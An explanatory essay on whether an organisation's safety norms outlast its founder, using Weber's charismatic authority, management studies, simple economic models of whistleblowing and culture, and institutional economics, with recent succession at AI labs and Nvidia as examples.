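# Do an organisation's safety norms last after its founder or charismatic leader leaves?

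## What does it mean for a safety norm to outlast a leader?

Some organisations that handle dangerous technology owe much of their caution to one person. A founder or chief executive asks about near-misses and backs people who stop work, and staff learn to behave accordingly. Eventually that leader retires, resigns, is dismissed or dies, and someone else takes over, a change called succession. Sociologists, economists and management researchers have studied which of an organisation's habits survive succession, using evidence from schools, start-ups, textile mills, an aluminium company and the US Navy's reactor programme. The question now matters in artificial intelligence too, because founders still run several of the companies building the most capable systems.

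### Norm, rule, routine and culture

Take a company that launches rockets, and an engineer there who may halt a launch if she thinks something is wrong.

A safety norm is a shared expectation in an organisation that people will act to prevent harm, even when doing so takes time or money, backed by approval or sanction. The rocket company has such a norm if the engineer's colleagues expect her to halt a launch over an odd valve reading, respect her when she does, and think worse of her when she keeps quiet. The expectation doesn't have to be written down, but it does have to be shared. If she would halt the launch out of private conscience while everyone around her resented it, the company would not have the norm.

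A company can have a written safety rule without the corresponding norm. For example, everyone may know that the launch manual lets any engineer responsible for a system stop the countdown, but also know that the last person who did so never got another promotion.

A routine is a pattern of action that people repeat together without deciding on it each time. For example, a launch director asks each engineer twenty minutes before ignition whether she is "go" or "no go". This makes it easier for an engineer to halt the launch, since she only has to answer a question instead of interrupting a room full of people. But over time, everyone may come to say "go" out of habit.

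Safety culture is the broadest of these terms. It means the beliefs and habits about danger that people across the organisation share and that newcomers learn from them. It guides people where no manual or checklist applies, such as when a technician drops a wrench near a fuel line with nobody watching and has to decide whether to report it. The norm about halting launches is part of this culture.

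A founder's departure puts written rules, norms and personal rules at risk to different degrees. The safety manual remains whoever is in charge. The norm of letting engineers halt a launch may have depended on the founder calling to thank each engineer who did so, and on the staff's awe of the founder, which the sociologist Max Weber called charismatic authority. Or a halt may have stood only because the founder trusted that particular engineer, in which case the company had a personal rule, one that depends on who is involved.

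### Words, behaviour and cost

When people say that a norm "survived", they may mean that the written rule is still in force, that engineers still halt launches, or that the company still accepts a serious loss when they do. One of these can be true without the others.

The written wording of a safety norm is the easiest part to keep and to check. A successor has little reason to strike a safety clause from the manual, since removing it would attract attention and leaving it in requires nothing of them. Behaviour is harder to observe, because someone has to count how often engineers saw a fault and what they did next. Even an accurate count can make the company look more committed to safety than it is. Suppose that after the founder retires, engineers still halt launches whenever there is a spare week in the schedule. Those halts are real, but the company gives up very little by making them.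 It gives up much more when a halt loses the launch window and perhaps the customer, and it may go years without facing that choice. Until it does, an outsider can't easily tell whether it would still halt the launch.

Two AI developers have recently said that they gave up some competitive advantage for safety. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in October 2026 that his company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". It had delayed its Mythos models over hacking risks, according to The Straits Times' *From anti-war physicist to AI power broker*. He was answering a critic who had objected to, among other things, a change in Anthropic's pledge to halt development if it could not minimise risks. Anthropic had therefore changed its written commitment while its chief executive pointed to a sacrifice made for safety,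 whereas the usual worry is that the commitment stays in place and the behaviour lapses. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports a similar claim from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which wrote that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September and that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Both companies are describing their own sacrifices, and each was led by a co-founder at the time, so the claims bear on whether a founder will accept such a loss but leave open whether a successor would.

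### Measuring persistence

Persistence is the share of a change made under a leader that remains a stated time after the leader has left. Suppose that before the founder took an interest, engineers in 20% of launch teams would halt a launch over a fault. Under the founder this rises to 80% of teams. Five years after the founder goes, it stands at 50%. The calculation is:

persistence = (level now − level before the leader) ÷ (level at departure − level before the leader) = (50 − 20) ÷ (80 − 20) = 30 ÷ 60 = 50%

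Suppose 20% of teams were careful before the founder introduced a safety norm, 80% were careful under the founder, and 50% are careful now that the founder has left. Half of the gain has lasted, because 30 of the 60 added percentage points remain. Dividing 50 by 80 would give 62.5%, but that credits the founder with the 20% of teams that were already careful.

The stated time matters because a practice at 50% after five years may be at 30% after ten. The result is negative if things end up worse than before the leader came, and exceeds 100% if the practice keeps spreading. The measure is close to useless when the original gain was small. If the practice rose only from 20% to 24%, a two-point drop would wipe out half the gain and could easily be noise.

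The answer also depends on what the researcher counts. In the same company, the rule might remain in every team's manual, so persistence would be 100% measured by the wording, 50% measured by halts, and lower still measured by expensive halts. A claim that "the norm lasted" means little unless the reader knows which of these the researcher measured.

### Why the figure can mislead

The calculation compares a company with its own past. Leaders mostly don't leave at random moments, so we can't safely attribute the lost half to the founder's departure. A recent departure in AI shows several of the difficulties together.

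In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, stepped down as chief executive to become the unit's chairman and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that the flagship model Gemini 3.5 Pro was by then months behind its June target and that senior researchers had left for OpenAI and Anthropic. She described the move as formalising a shift away from day-to-day management. The lab was therefore changing before he stepped down, the date a before-and-after comparison would use, and his influence on daily work had probably already begun to fade. He also stayed involved as chairman, and his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, says that the two still work closely together.

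Successors are also appointed to do a particular job. According to Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026), Kavukcuoglu had been the lab's chief technology officer, took charge of developing the Gemini models, and has since called being at the frontier "priority zero". When a parent company promotes someone to catch up with competitors and caution then weakens, the reason may be that the people at the top wanted something different, rather than that the old norm decayed. They might have pressed the founder for the same thing had he stayed.

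Results can also lag behind the decisions that produced them. By November Google had released four new Gemini models and regained its standing. Kavukcuoglu, the new head, attributed this to bets the lab had made six or seven months earlier, before he took over. He said this in a Financial Times interview that also appeared in Arabic, under Morris's byline, as *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*. Safety work could show the same lag. A successor may enjoy years of good results from inspections the founder paid for, or take the blame for maintenance the founder put off.

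Conditions outside an organisation also change. In September 2026, a month after the change at Google DeepMind, Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would slow down too, according to WOKV's *Who is Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic?*. If Google DeepMind had become more careful that autumn, an observer looking only at that lab might have credited Kavukcuoglu with a change that was happening across the industry.

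### What a comparison group adds

The usual remedy is to track similar organisations over the same years. Two groups are useful, each for a different question. The figures below are invented and continue the rocket example.

| Share of teams in which engineers halt over a fault | Before the leader | At the departure | Five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company whose founder left | 20% | 80% | 50% |
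| Similar companies whose founders stayed | 20% | 80% | 65% |
| Similar companies that never had such a founder | 20% | 20% | 40% |

We can estimate the effect of the founder's departure by comparing the company with others whose founders stayed. Those companies also fell, from 80% to 65%, perhaps because budgets tightened everywhere. About 15 of the 30 points that the company lost would therefore probably have been lost even if its founder had stayed.

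Companies that never had such a founder also rose from 20% to 40%, say because a regulator began to demand it. The founder's lasting contribution is therefore the 10 points between 40% and 50%, or about 17% of the original 60-point gain, rather than the 50% given by the simple calculation.

A randomised trial in Indian textile firms used a comparison of this second kind. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial, in which the researchers worked with a consulting company between 2008 and 2010 to improve management, using 28 plants in 17 firms. They returned nine years after the experiment. The plants that had received help had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but were still well ahead of the control plants, according to the published version of the study (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020). Without the control plants,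 a reader could not tell whether the surviving practices came from the consultants or from a general improvement in Indian weaving. The comparison is weakened by copying, because many practices spread between plants of the same firm, and a control plant that copies a treated one makes the lasting effect look smaller than it is.

Managerial turnover was among the most common reasons the firms gave for dropping a practice. This fits the idea that practices are lost when people leave, but it is weaker evidence than the rest of the study, which assigned consultants to plants at random but did not randomise which managers left. A plant in trouble might lose its manager and its good practices for the same underlying reason.

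The same objection applies to the companies in the table whose founders stayed. They are a fair comparison only if they would have followed the same path as the company that lost its founder, but founders often stay because things are going well.

### How a premature-death design works

A premature-death design is a study that uses leaders' unexpected deaths to separate the effect of a departure from its causes. Events in a company may lead its founder to resign, but they almost certainly don't cause the founder's death in a road accident.

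The researcher uses a large set of records linking people to their employers to find firms whose founder died young. The researcher matches each one with a firm of similar age, size and industry whose founder lived, then follows both from some years before the death to some years after it. If the two firms followed similar trends before the death and diverged afterwards, the loss of the founder is the most likely explanation. The years before the death provide a baseline and also test the match, since firms that were already diverging were poorly matched.

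Such deaths are rare, so the method needs many firms. In *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023) used administrative data on all US start-ups and counted deaths among early employees as well as founders. According to a summary in Macro Hive's *Successful start ups build strong founding teams*, the data cover more than 6 million start-ups and 72 million founding team members, and a death counts as premature if it occurs before age 60.

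*Founder Turnover and Organizational Change* examines all founder exits in its data, then only premature deaths. Both analyses found effects in the same direction, which suggests that the pattern was not due solely to which founders leave. Danny Kim, one of the researchers, explains in Knowledge at Wharton's *What happens to a business when the founder leaves* that they needed unexpected departures to show causation rather than just correlation. Findings across this literature vary a good deal. An early study by Hans Hvide found almost no effect on performance, as Lien (2008) noted in *Dead Founders*.

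A sudden departure is not always useful in this way. Jensen Huang, co-founder of the chip company Nvidia, resigned with immediate effect on 11 November 2026. Three days earlier the board had announced an investigation, after press reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him, and the shares fell by as much as 19% within a week, according to The Vanguard USA's *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim* (2026). Investors soon urged the board to reconsider, as Hindustan Times' *AI Industry 'will be fine' after Jensen Huang's ouster from Nvidia* reports. Any change at Nvidia over the next year could come from Huang's absence, the scandal, or the hope that he returns.

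Studying norms through leaders' deaths has its own drawbacks. Grief, and often a dispute over who inherits the shares, may disturb a firm quite apart from the loss of its leader. Some founders who die before 60 have already stepped back during a long illness. More importantly, a founder who dies suddenly has had no chance to prepare a successor, so the results may overstate the harm done by a retirement planned years ahead. Researchers are also limited to what the records hold. For start-ups, these cover things like headcount, revenue and which employees stay, the subject of *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention*, a US Census Bureau working paper, but no government database records whether an engineer felt able to stop a launch.

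### Which AI labs do founders run?

A founder-led AI lab is a developer of advanced AI with a founder as chief executive or in decisive control. At the start of December 2026, at least three leading developers fit this definition. Co-founder Sam Altman was still OpenAI's chief executive on 1 December (Business Standard, *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'*, 2026), and Dario Amodei led Anthropic through its stock market listing on 19 November (ABC News, *Who is Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic?*, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI now belongs to SpaceX, where he holds about 82% of the votes (NewsBreak, *Who Owns xAI in 2026?*, 2026). Google DeepMind stopped fitting the definition in August, although Google co-founder Sergey Brin has come out of retirement to drive Google's AI work. The change since October is at Nvidia, which also develops the Nemotron models (Jolyen, *Jensen Huang's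 Resignation Raises Questions Over Nvidia's Open AI Strategy*, 2026). Its finance chief, Colette Kress, is running the company until the board finds a permanent successor to Jensen Huang.

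## Why does a norm come to depend on one person?

When a founder such as Huang leaves, the company keeps its manuals, staff and budget. If people then behave differently, they may have been responding to something other than these. Weber thought that followers sometimes obey a leader as a person rather than as the holder of a post, and he worked out what tends to happen once that person is gone. But he was thinking more of prophets and warlords than of chief executives, and he didn't ask why an individual engineer would report a fault. Economic reasoning helps more with that question, and it doesn't assume that anyone is in awe of the founder.

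### Weber on charismatic authority

Weber, in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, distinguished three grounds on which people accept someone's right to give them orders. Under legal authority, they obey rules, and they obey an official only within the powers those rules give the office. Under traditional authority, they obey whoever holds a position that long custom has made sacred, such as a chief. Under charismatic authority, they obey a particular person because they believe the person has exceptional qualities. Weber expected real cases to mix the three. A founder who runs a company usually has legal authority from the board and may also have charismatic authority.

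A charismatic leader's authority depends on followers believing that the leader has exceptional qualities, whether or not this is true, and regarding obedience as a duty. Weber put war heroes in the same class as Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, who he thought might have been a sophisticated swindler.

In its pure form, such a group has no officials, careers or fixed areas of responsibility. The leader calls on people who seem to have the right qualities, and steps in whenever one of them seems unable to handle a task. The group also has no formal rules, so the leader decides each case afresh and can overrule anything written down. In the rocket company, a halted launch would stay halted because the founder says so each time. A safety norm the founder backs in this way can be stronger than anything in a manual, since the founder can override the budget or an angry customer, but nobody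 else in the company can do the same.

Weber gave two reasons why this arrangement doesn't last. One is that followers stop believing in a leader who fails for long enough, especially if they stop benefiting. Taylor, in *What happens to a leader when charisma fades?*, applies this to business. Nobody can guarantee continuous success, he argues, so leaders who rely on charisma should expect to lose it, and their everyday authority will fade. A safety norm that rests on the founder's charisma could therefore weaken while the founder is still in charge, for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a product that fails to sell.

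The other reason is that most followers eventually want a family, an income and a secure position, although a few enthusiasts may live on gifts or plunder for the sake of a mission. Weber concluded that charismatic authority exists in its pure form only when it first emerges. It "cannot remain stable, but becomes either traditionalized or rationalized, or a combination of both".

### Finding a successor

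The followers' interest in keeping the group going becomes obvious when the leader disappears. Weber listed six ways they may find a replacement.

| How followers find a successor | Weber's example | Why they accept the successor |
|---|---|---|
| They search for someone with the right signs | The choice of a new Dalai Lama | The person meets known criteria |
| They consult an oracle or draw lots | Saul, by tradition the choice of a war oracle | They trust the method |
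| The leader names someone | The early Roman magistrates | The leader made the choice |
| The leader's staff name someone and the community agrees | Bishops and the Pope | The right people made the choice in the right way |
| A relative inherits | Hereditary monarchy | The person belongs to the right family |
| A ritual passes the quality on | The anointing of priests | The person has gone through the ritual |

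In each case the followers have a reason to obey that didn't exist under the founder, such as a procedure or a bloodline. The successor may have no exceptional qualities, as Weber said explicitly of hereditary rulers.

Companies often combine the third and fourth methods, with the founder naming a favourite and the board confirming the choice. This may be a less safe way to keep a founder's norms than it seems, because the founder's endorsement may do little for the successor's authority. *Charisma lives on*, a study of the political movements that Juan Perón founded in Argentina and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela, suggests that handpicked successors struggle to establish authority of their own. According to the study, leaders who emerge by themselves years later do better, particularly if a crisis lets them pose as heroes in the founder's style, but their success is temporary because no institutions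 support their policies.

A chief executive who succeeds a charismatic leader has an easier start than a politician who does, because the board's appointment brings the power to hire, fire and spend. Staff will probably follow the new chief executive on schedules and budgets from the first day, but it's less clear that they will risk their careers on the new chief executive's word, as a safety norm may require.

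### Routinisation into tradition or office

Choosing a successor is only part of what Weber called routinisation, the change of charismatic authority into custom, office or written rule. He thought the more basic problem was turning a band of followers into a staff that could handle ordinary work. The followers turn their roles into posts with a settled income and begin to demand training or tests from anyone who wants to join. A truly charismatic leader can refuse these requirements, but a successor chosen by the staff cannot. Weber expected conflict along the way, because people remember who had a personal claim on the old leader. He gave the example of the power to absolve sins, which originally belonged to martyrs and ascetics because of their personal standing and later to bishops and priests because of their office.

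The founder's power to defend a halted launch could change in the same way. If it becomes a tradition, engineers keep halting launches because that is how the founder did things. If it becomes an office, the company appoints a launch-safety officer who can stop the countdown whoever is chief executive. Weber, in the 1978 edition of *Economy and Society*, wrote that a modern official is loyal to impersonal purposes, while a disciple has faith in a person. People can also transfer some of their awe of the founder to the post. William Swatos, in an encyclopedia entry on routinisation, describes religious offices that people treat as sacred whatever the holder's moral character. A launch-safety officer with a little of that standing could stop a launch even if they were dull or unpopular. Institutional economists have studied how well such impersonal rules hold.

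A tradition is less secure, because nobody can ask an absent founder what it means. Meziani, Sergi and Langley (2025), in *Enrolling deceased founders in times of change or discontinuity*, studied three organisations whose leaders invoked dead founders during a difficult change, including Hewlett-Packard at the time of its proposed merger with Compaq in 2002. They found that a leader's opponents could invoke the same founder. They also describe earlier research on a financial cooperative that had invoked its founder for 80 years. Its publications first quoted him to argue against change, and later presented him as a visionary who would have welcomed it. Staff at the rocket company might likewise remember their founder either for halting launches or for daring to launch.

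### What studies of companies have found

Researchers have tested very little of this in companies. The leadership theorists Conger and Kanungo wrote in 1998 that "we know almost nothing about the routinization of charismatic leadership". The dissertation *How is charisma routinized?* quotes them and describes the little work that existed. Trice and Beyer (1986) drew on Weber to set out five elements of charisma and five of its routinisation, and Beyer later applied the theory to a real organisation.

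Sematech was a research consortium of American chip manufacturers. Its first chief executive, Robert Noyce, had co-invented the integrated circuit and co-founded Intel, and he ran Sematech for the last two years of his life (Berlin, *Entrepreneurship and the Rise of Silicon Valley*). In *Transforming an industry in crisis*, Beyer and Browning (1999) used interviews, archives and their own observations to trace what happened to his influence. They concluded that his vision persisted after his death through routines that Sematech had already established. Nobody had to reconstruct what Noyce wanted, because people were already working that way when he died.

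Sematech also fits Weber's scheme in an unexpected way, because Noyce's authority went into a participative, democratic culture. According to MIT Technology Review (2011), several observers credit Noyce with Sematech's no-nonsense culture. The article cites Browning's view that his egalitarian style caused some chaos and frustration among managers at first but limited bureaucracy.

This evidence is encouraging but thin. Browning contributed to both accounts, and neither compares Sematech with a similar body that lost its leader without having set up such routines. Other industry leaders had deliberately supported Noyce's authority, and many of them shared a history with him, so he wasn't sustaining the culture alone. A vision is also easier to keep than a habit of accepting losses for the sake of safety. The dissertation's computer simulation of Trice and Beyer's theory doesn't count as a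 second case because it took its data from the Sematech study.

In *Like a phoenix from the ashes*, Petit (2012) traced the tumultuous 30-year career of a European chief executive to find out what becomes of charismatic leaders after their peak. She presented it as the first case study of charismatic routinisation at the top, and treated the transformation of charisma as inevitable in the long run. The career illustrates Weber's idea of routinisation and supports applying it to business, but one career can't establish that the transformation is inevitable. Petit also studied the chief executive's charisma rather than the company's practices, and either could fade while the other lasted.

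David Waldman, a management professor whom Bennett Voyles cites, separates "generative" charismatic leaders, whose organisations can keep growing without them, from "personalized" ones, whose companies end up dysfunctional. Waldman puts Steve Jobs in both groups, since Apple floundered after forcing him out but was in good shape when he died in 2011. The labels seem to depend on what happens after a leader goes, so they don't help a board that wants to know beforehand how its company will fare. To judge that, the board would have to look at what its leader does to keep a norm going and ask who else could do it.

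### Four ways a leader keeps a norm going

A leader can choose people who already care about safety. Chief executives of American companies once often chose their own boards, which then tended to perpetuate themselves, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Cult of the Charismatic CEO*. The article is about entrenched management, but a founder could likewise leave a cautious board that keeps picking cautious directors. Something similar can happen at lower levels. *Charisma and Subcultural Bureaucracy* (McDonnell, 2014) describes pockets of excellent administration inside poorly run systems, which bring together the few people with the experience and inclination to work that way. Careful staff can stay after the founder leaves, so this influence should fade slowly, as they leave and the successor replaces them. But if the founder actually chose them for personal loyalty, they may leave together.

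A norm can also depend on what the leader pays attention to. Employees usually have more goals than they can meet, and they learn which ones matter from what the boss asks about. If the founder opens every Monday meeting with last week's near-misses, managers will make sure they know about them beforehand. The practice takes almost no effort, and a successor can end it unintentionally by asking about sales first. People usually mean this kind of attention when they credit a chief executive with reducing injuries, as many have done at the aluminium company Alcoa.

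Punishing and protecting people requires more sacrifice from the leader. A founder can dismiss a manager who buried a report, and can shield the engineer whose report lost the company a customer. But protection has to last. An engineer who halts a launch today may come up for promotion in three years, when the manager she embarrassed has a vote. If she expects the founder to have retired by then, she already has less reason to rely on the founder's protection. A norm can therefore start to weaken when people begin to expect the founder to leave, well before it happens.

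Finally, a leader settles what people expect of each other. An engineer is more willing to halt a launch if she thinks her colleagues will back her, and they are more willing to back her if they think others will too. Everyone knows where the founder stands and knows that everyone else knows. A change of leader makes the whole company less sure what to expect of each other. Even an engineer who trusts the successor may keep quiet if she suspects that her colleagues don't share her trust. These expectations can also pass to newcomers who never met the founder, a process researchers have studied in the laboratory.

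### Why reporting can stop although nobody's values change

Suppose that an engineer finds a hairline crack in a fuel tank. If she reports it and management backs her, she gains B, which covers the satisfaction of fixing the problem and her colleagues' respect. If management doesn't back her, she loses C, perhaps a promotion. If she keeps quiet, she neither gains nor loses. Let q be the chance, as she sees it, that management will back her. Reporting is then worth qB − (1 − q)C to her on average, which is positive when

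q > C ÷ (B + C)

If B is 2 and C is 6, a failed report hurts three times as much as a successful one helps. The threshold is then 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75, so she reports only if she is more than 75% sure of support.

| Who is in charge | Chance of backing (q) | Cost if not backed (C) | Threshold | Average value of reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The founder, whom she trusts | 0.9 | 6 | 0.75 | +1.2 |
| A successor she doesn't know | 0.6 | 6 | 0.75 | −1.2 |
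| The same successor, with protection for people who report | 0.6 | 1 | 0.33 | +0.8 |

An employee reports a crack under the founder but keeps quiet about one under the successor. She cares about safety as much as before, and the successor may care about it as much as the founder did. The only change is that she is less sure of support. An outsider would think the company had stopped caring about safety.

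The silence can also last, because she can only learn whether the successor backs people if somebody reports something. Suppose she holds her estimate of 0.6 as firmly as if she had seen the successor back three reports out of five. She would then need to see the successor back the next four reports, making seven out of nine, before her estimate passed 0.75. If every engineer waits for someone else to go first, those reports never come, and a well-meaning successor has no chance to prove it. New leaders can help keep the norm by finding an early case and backing the engineer publicly.

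Protection works faster because it doesn't depend on her opinion of the successor. If the company guarantees that a report can't affect her promotion, and C falls from 6 to 1, the threshold drops to one third and she reports again. Rewards are less effective with these numbers, since doubling B to 4 lowers the threshold only to 0.6, which leaves her undecided. The protection does have to be one the successor can't withdraw, because otherwise she has to guess about that as well.

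Real engineers differ more than this. Some would report a crack whatever the consequences for them, while others have a mortgage and a visa that depends on the job. Reporting would therefore decline gradually after the founder left, probably starting with the people who had the most to lose.

### When many people's effort depends on the same culture

The engineer decides alone, but the culture around her comes from thousands of people who each do a little more than their job requires. In *Corporate Culture and Organizational Fragility*, Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2023) built a mathematical model of such an organisation to explain why anyone in a large company bothers to keep up its culture. They found that the reason people keep it up also makes it easy to break.

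The organisation in the model has one main project that needs m types of input, and n colleagues could supply each type. Each colleague's task needs inputs from other colleagues in the same way, through many layers. To launch a rocket, for example, the launch team may need a tested engine and checked software, and the engine team needs parts and test results of its own. Each collaboration works with probability π, which represents the strength of the culture. A stronger culture means fewer misunderstandings and more people who document their work.

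Let r be the chance that a task succeeds. A colleague's contribution is usable if the colleague's own task succeeds and the collaboration works, which has probability πr. All n possible suppliers of an input fail with probability (1 − πr)^n. The task needs at least one working supplier for each of the m types, so

r = (1 − (1 − πr)^n)^m

With m = 2 and n = 2, the equation gives the project a 97% chance of success if collaborations work 90% of the time. At 85% the chance is still 86%, but at 84% it is zero. The threshold is about 84.4%, and below it failures accumulate from layer to layer until the project has no chance of success. The drop is vertical only because the model has infinitely many layers, and with a finite number it would be steep instead. Tasks that need only one type of input at each stage have no such sudden drop.

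Workers in the model choose how much effort to put into the culture. Each bears the burden of their own effort, but everyone benefits if the project succeeds. In a company of 10,000 people, one person's effort hardly changes the culture, so it is worthwhile only if a tiny improvement in the culture makes a large difference to the project. This is true only immediately above the cliff edge. Elsewhere, each worker does better to leave the effort to others. Elliott and colleagues prove that, as the organisation grows, any stable situation in which people contribute must lie close to the edge. A situation in which nobody contributes is also always stable.

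A new chief executive can cause the culture of such a company to collapse. In the model, the culture has a baseline strength that depends on which kinds of culture the leader can run, not on the workers' effort. Perhaps the founder could run an organisation on blunt technical argument and the successor can't. If this lowers the strength of the culture from 85% to 83% before people can adjust, complex projects fail. Given time, workers may try harder and make up the whole difference. But if the baseline falls far enough, the only stable outcome is that everyone stops contributing. A new leader may also suit the company better and raise the baseline.

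It does imply that modest improvements in procedure may not make the company any safer from shocks. While the culture still needs voluntary effort to reach the threshold, people respond to a slightly better baseline by making less effort, so the company stays near the threshold. The company can withstand a bad appointment only when the baseline is above the threshold without that effort. Close working relationships may help too. In related work, the same economists found that people who invest in their own collaborations, rather than in the company's culture as a whole, can end up well clear of the threshold.

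The model is theoretical and fits safety norms imperfectly. Its workers keep contributing because the project would visibly suffer if they didn't. Neglecting safety often has the opposite effect, since a company that stops reporting cracks may launch on time for years and look more productive than before. The pressure that keeps workers contributing would then be missing, and the norm could decay unnoticed. The model also assumes that no individual's effort counts for much in a large organisation. That assumption fails for a founder who personally defends every halted launch. When that founder left, the company would lose their share of the effort on top of any change in the baseline.

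Elliott and colleagues observe that organisations with strong cultures often seem to appoint leaders from within, and suggest this helps maintain the culture. An insider is more likely to be able to run the company the way its people already know. Companies also promote insiders for other reasons, so the pattern only weakly supports the model. The engineer with the cracked fuel tank has a further reason to prefer an insider, because she may already have seen how this person treats people who report problems. Her estimate may stay close to the 0.9 she had under the founder if the insider has a record of backing them, but she would be better off with a stranger if she once watched that person bury a report.

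## How do personal rules differ from impersonal ones?

The engineer who hopes that an insider will become the next chief executive is relying on what she knows about one person. She would be safer if it didn't matter who got the job. Institutional economists, who study how rules shape cooperation, have tried to explain how whole societies reach the point where it doesn't matter who is in charge. They call a rule impersonal if it applies equally to everyone it covers, and personal if it depends on who is involved. Most of their examples concern kings, popes and merchants, so their conclusions may not hold for a company that launches rockets.

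### Limited and open access

*A Conceptual Framework for Interpreting Recorded Human History* (North, Wallis and Weingast, 2006) builds its theory from the case of two neighbouring warlords, neither of whom can safely disarm first. If each recognises the other's control over his own land and workers, both become richer than they would be at war, and each can see that the other would lose by attacking. To protect this extra income, which keeps the peace, the warlords stop other people from setting up rival organisations, and share out offices and trading rights among those who could otherwise cause trouble.

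North and his co-authors think most societies of the past 10,000 years have been what they call limited access orders. The important rules in these societies are personal, because a privilege is worth more when others lack it, and people receive privileges according to how dangerous or useful they are. In an open access order, any citizen can form a company or a political party on the same terms as anyone else, and competition between these organisations maintains order. North and his co-authors count about two dozen countries that have become open access orders.

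Powerful people have little reason to give up their privileges. To explain why they ever would, North and colleagues propose three "doorstep conditions". These conditions can arise because they suit the powerful, and they make open access possible but not inevitable.

Rule of law for elites means that courts bind powerful people and treat those of the same standing alike, even if they treat everyone else worse. For example, *Violence and Social Orders* (North, Wallis and Weingast, 2009) describes how English landowners came to hold land on the same terms by 1660. Until then, a powerful lord had an advantage in court, so the security of an estate depended partly on who owned it.

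Consolidated control of the military means that one political body commands all the armed forces, under agreed limits on using them against members of the ruling group. Without it, a merchant needs an ally with soldiers in case of civil war, and his contracts are only as safe as that alliance.

The remaining condition is that the powerful have perpetually lived organisations, including the state itself. It has the most to do with succession.

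### Organisations that outlive their members

An organisation is perpetually lived if its existence and obligations don't end when its members leave or die. A partnership is not, because the partners must re-form it whenever one of them dies or withdraws. A corporation normally is, because it continues whoever its members are and no single member can dissolve it at will. North and colleagues make an exception for a corporation in which one person has majority control. Elon Musk has that kind of control over SpaceX, and so over xAI.

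An institution can last a long time while its rules still depend on who is in charge. The institutions around the Roman emperor lasted for centuries, but each emperor was above the law and could overturn whatever his predecessor had agreed. Emperors named heirs in their wills, but their successors routinely ignored the wills and occasionally killed the person named. North and colleagues therefore call Rome's institutions durable but not perpetually lived. A company can likewise keep its name and headquarters for fifty years while each new chief executive cancels the previous one's promises.

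American state treasuries show how an organisation can depend on one official even when the post is permanent. After the Revolution, according to North and Wallis, the accounts in almost every state legally belonged to the treasurer as an individual. When he died or resigned, the state had to audit them, and if they didn't balance, the state could spend years in court. Making the treasury a lasting organisation didn't end fraud, but it made it easier to stop treasurers gambling with the state's money. A rocket company depends on its founder, as the early states depended on their treasurers, if he keeps the history of near-misses in his head.

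### What a promise is worth when it binds the next leader

Suppose a king borrows money and has a 10% chance each year of dying or losing his throne. His successor is free to ignore the debt, and lenders think there is a 20% chance that he would pay it. Let s be the chance that the king is still there when the debt falls due, and b the chance that a successor would honour it. Leaving interest aside, each £100 he promises is worth

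£100 × [s + (1 − s)b]

| Years until the debt is due | Chance the king is still there (s) | Worth if the successor may refuse (b = 0.2) | Worth if the successor must pay (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | £92 | £100 |
| 3 | 73% | £78 | £100 |
| 10 | 35% | £48 | £100 |

This hurts the king too. To borrow £100 for ten years, he must promise to repay about £209, even if he fully intends to pay. A leader who wants others to take long-term risks for him therefore has a selfish reason to bind his successor, as does a founder who wants engineers to risk their careers by reporting hazards.

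North (1991), in *Institutions*, describes two ways property could become safe enough for people to lend. The ruler could refrain from seizing it, or other people could limit his power to do so. Restraint seldom lasted long, because repeated wars left rulers short of money. England took the other course after the revolution of 1688, when Parliament became supreme over the crown. The king and Parliament together then became responsible for the debt, as a body that continued whoever was king. A founder's personal restraint, like a ruler's, may last for years and then give way in the first serious cash crisis.

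Binding a leader to a promise also requires someone else who can hold him to it. European lawyers came to separate the king as a man from the office of king, which would outlast him. But North and Wallis argue that a king's promise to respect the limits of his office wasn't believable unless he needed the consent of a second lasting body, such as a parliament.

The Council of Constance, which opened in 1414, gave final authority in the church to general councils that were to meet regularly. By the middle of the century, popes had stopped calling them. The arrangement relied on the pope to summon the people who were supposed to constrain him. A safety committee that meets only when the chief executive convenes it has the same defect.

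### What makes a rule impersonal

Wallis (2011), in *Institutions, organizations, impersonality, and interests*, reserves "impersonal" for treating everyone the same. He calls dealings between strangers "anonymous", though people often call them impersonal too. Medieval merchants traded with strangers, but they knew which town or guild each one came from and could count on that group to discipline him. A trader with no such group behind him would have got different terms. In the rocket company, a manager who trusts a new engineer because she comes from the founder's old firm is treating her anonymously but not impersonally, since her treatment still depends on who she is.

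In *Coordination and Coercion*, a rough working draft, Wallis and North (2013) count a rule as impersonal only if both the rule and its enforcement are the same for everyone it covers. A company that gives every engineer the right to halt a launch still has a personal rule if managers punish engineers for using it but excuse the founder's friends. Wallis and North add that repeated dealings usually can't support impersonal rules. When two people keep an agreement because each wants the other's future cooperation, its strength depends on how much each has to offer. Managers will therefore listen to an engineer they can't replace, but may not listen to a contractor on a three-month job.

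This seems right for dealings between individuals, though the word "usually" is important. A shop may refund every dissatisfied customer, including tourists who will never return, to protect its reputation. Repeated dealings support equal treatment here because the lasting relationship is between the shop and the public, who can see how it behaves.

### Equal treatment and survival

Whether a rule treats people alike does not determine whether it survives a change of ruler, and historical examples exist of all four combinations.

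| Rule | Did it treat those it covered alike? | Did it outlast the ruler? |
|---|---|---|
| English freeholders' right to pass land to their heirs | Yes | Yes |
| The English East India Company's trading privileges | No | Yes |
| The duty of popes to call regular general councils | Yes | No |
| A private agreement with a Roman emperor | No | Only if the next emperor agreed |

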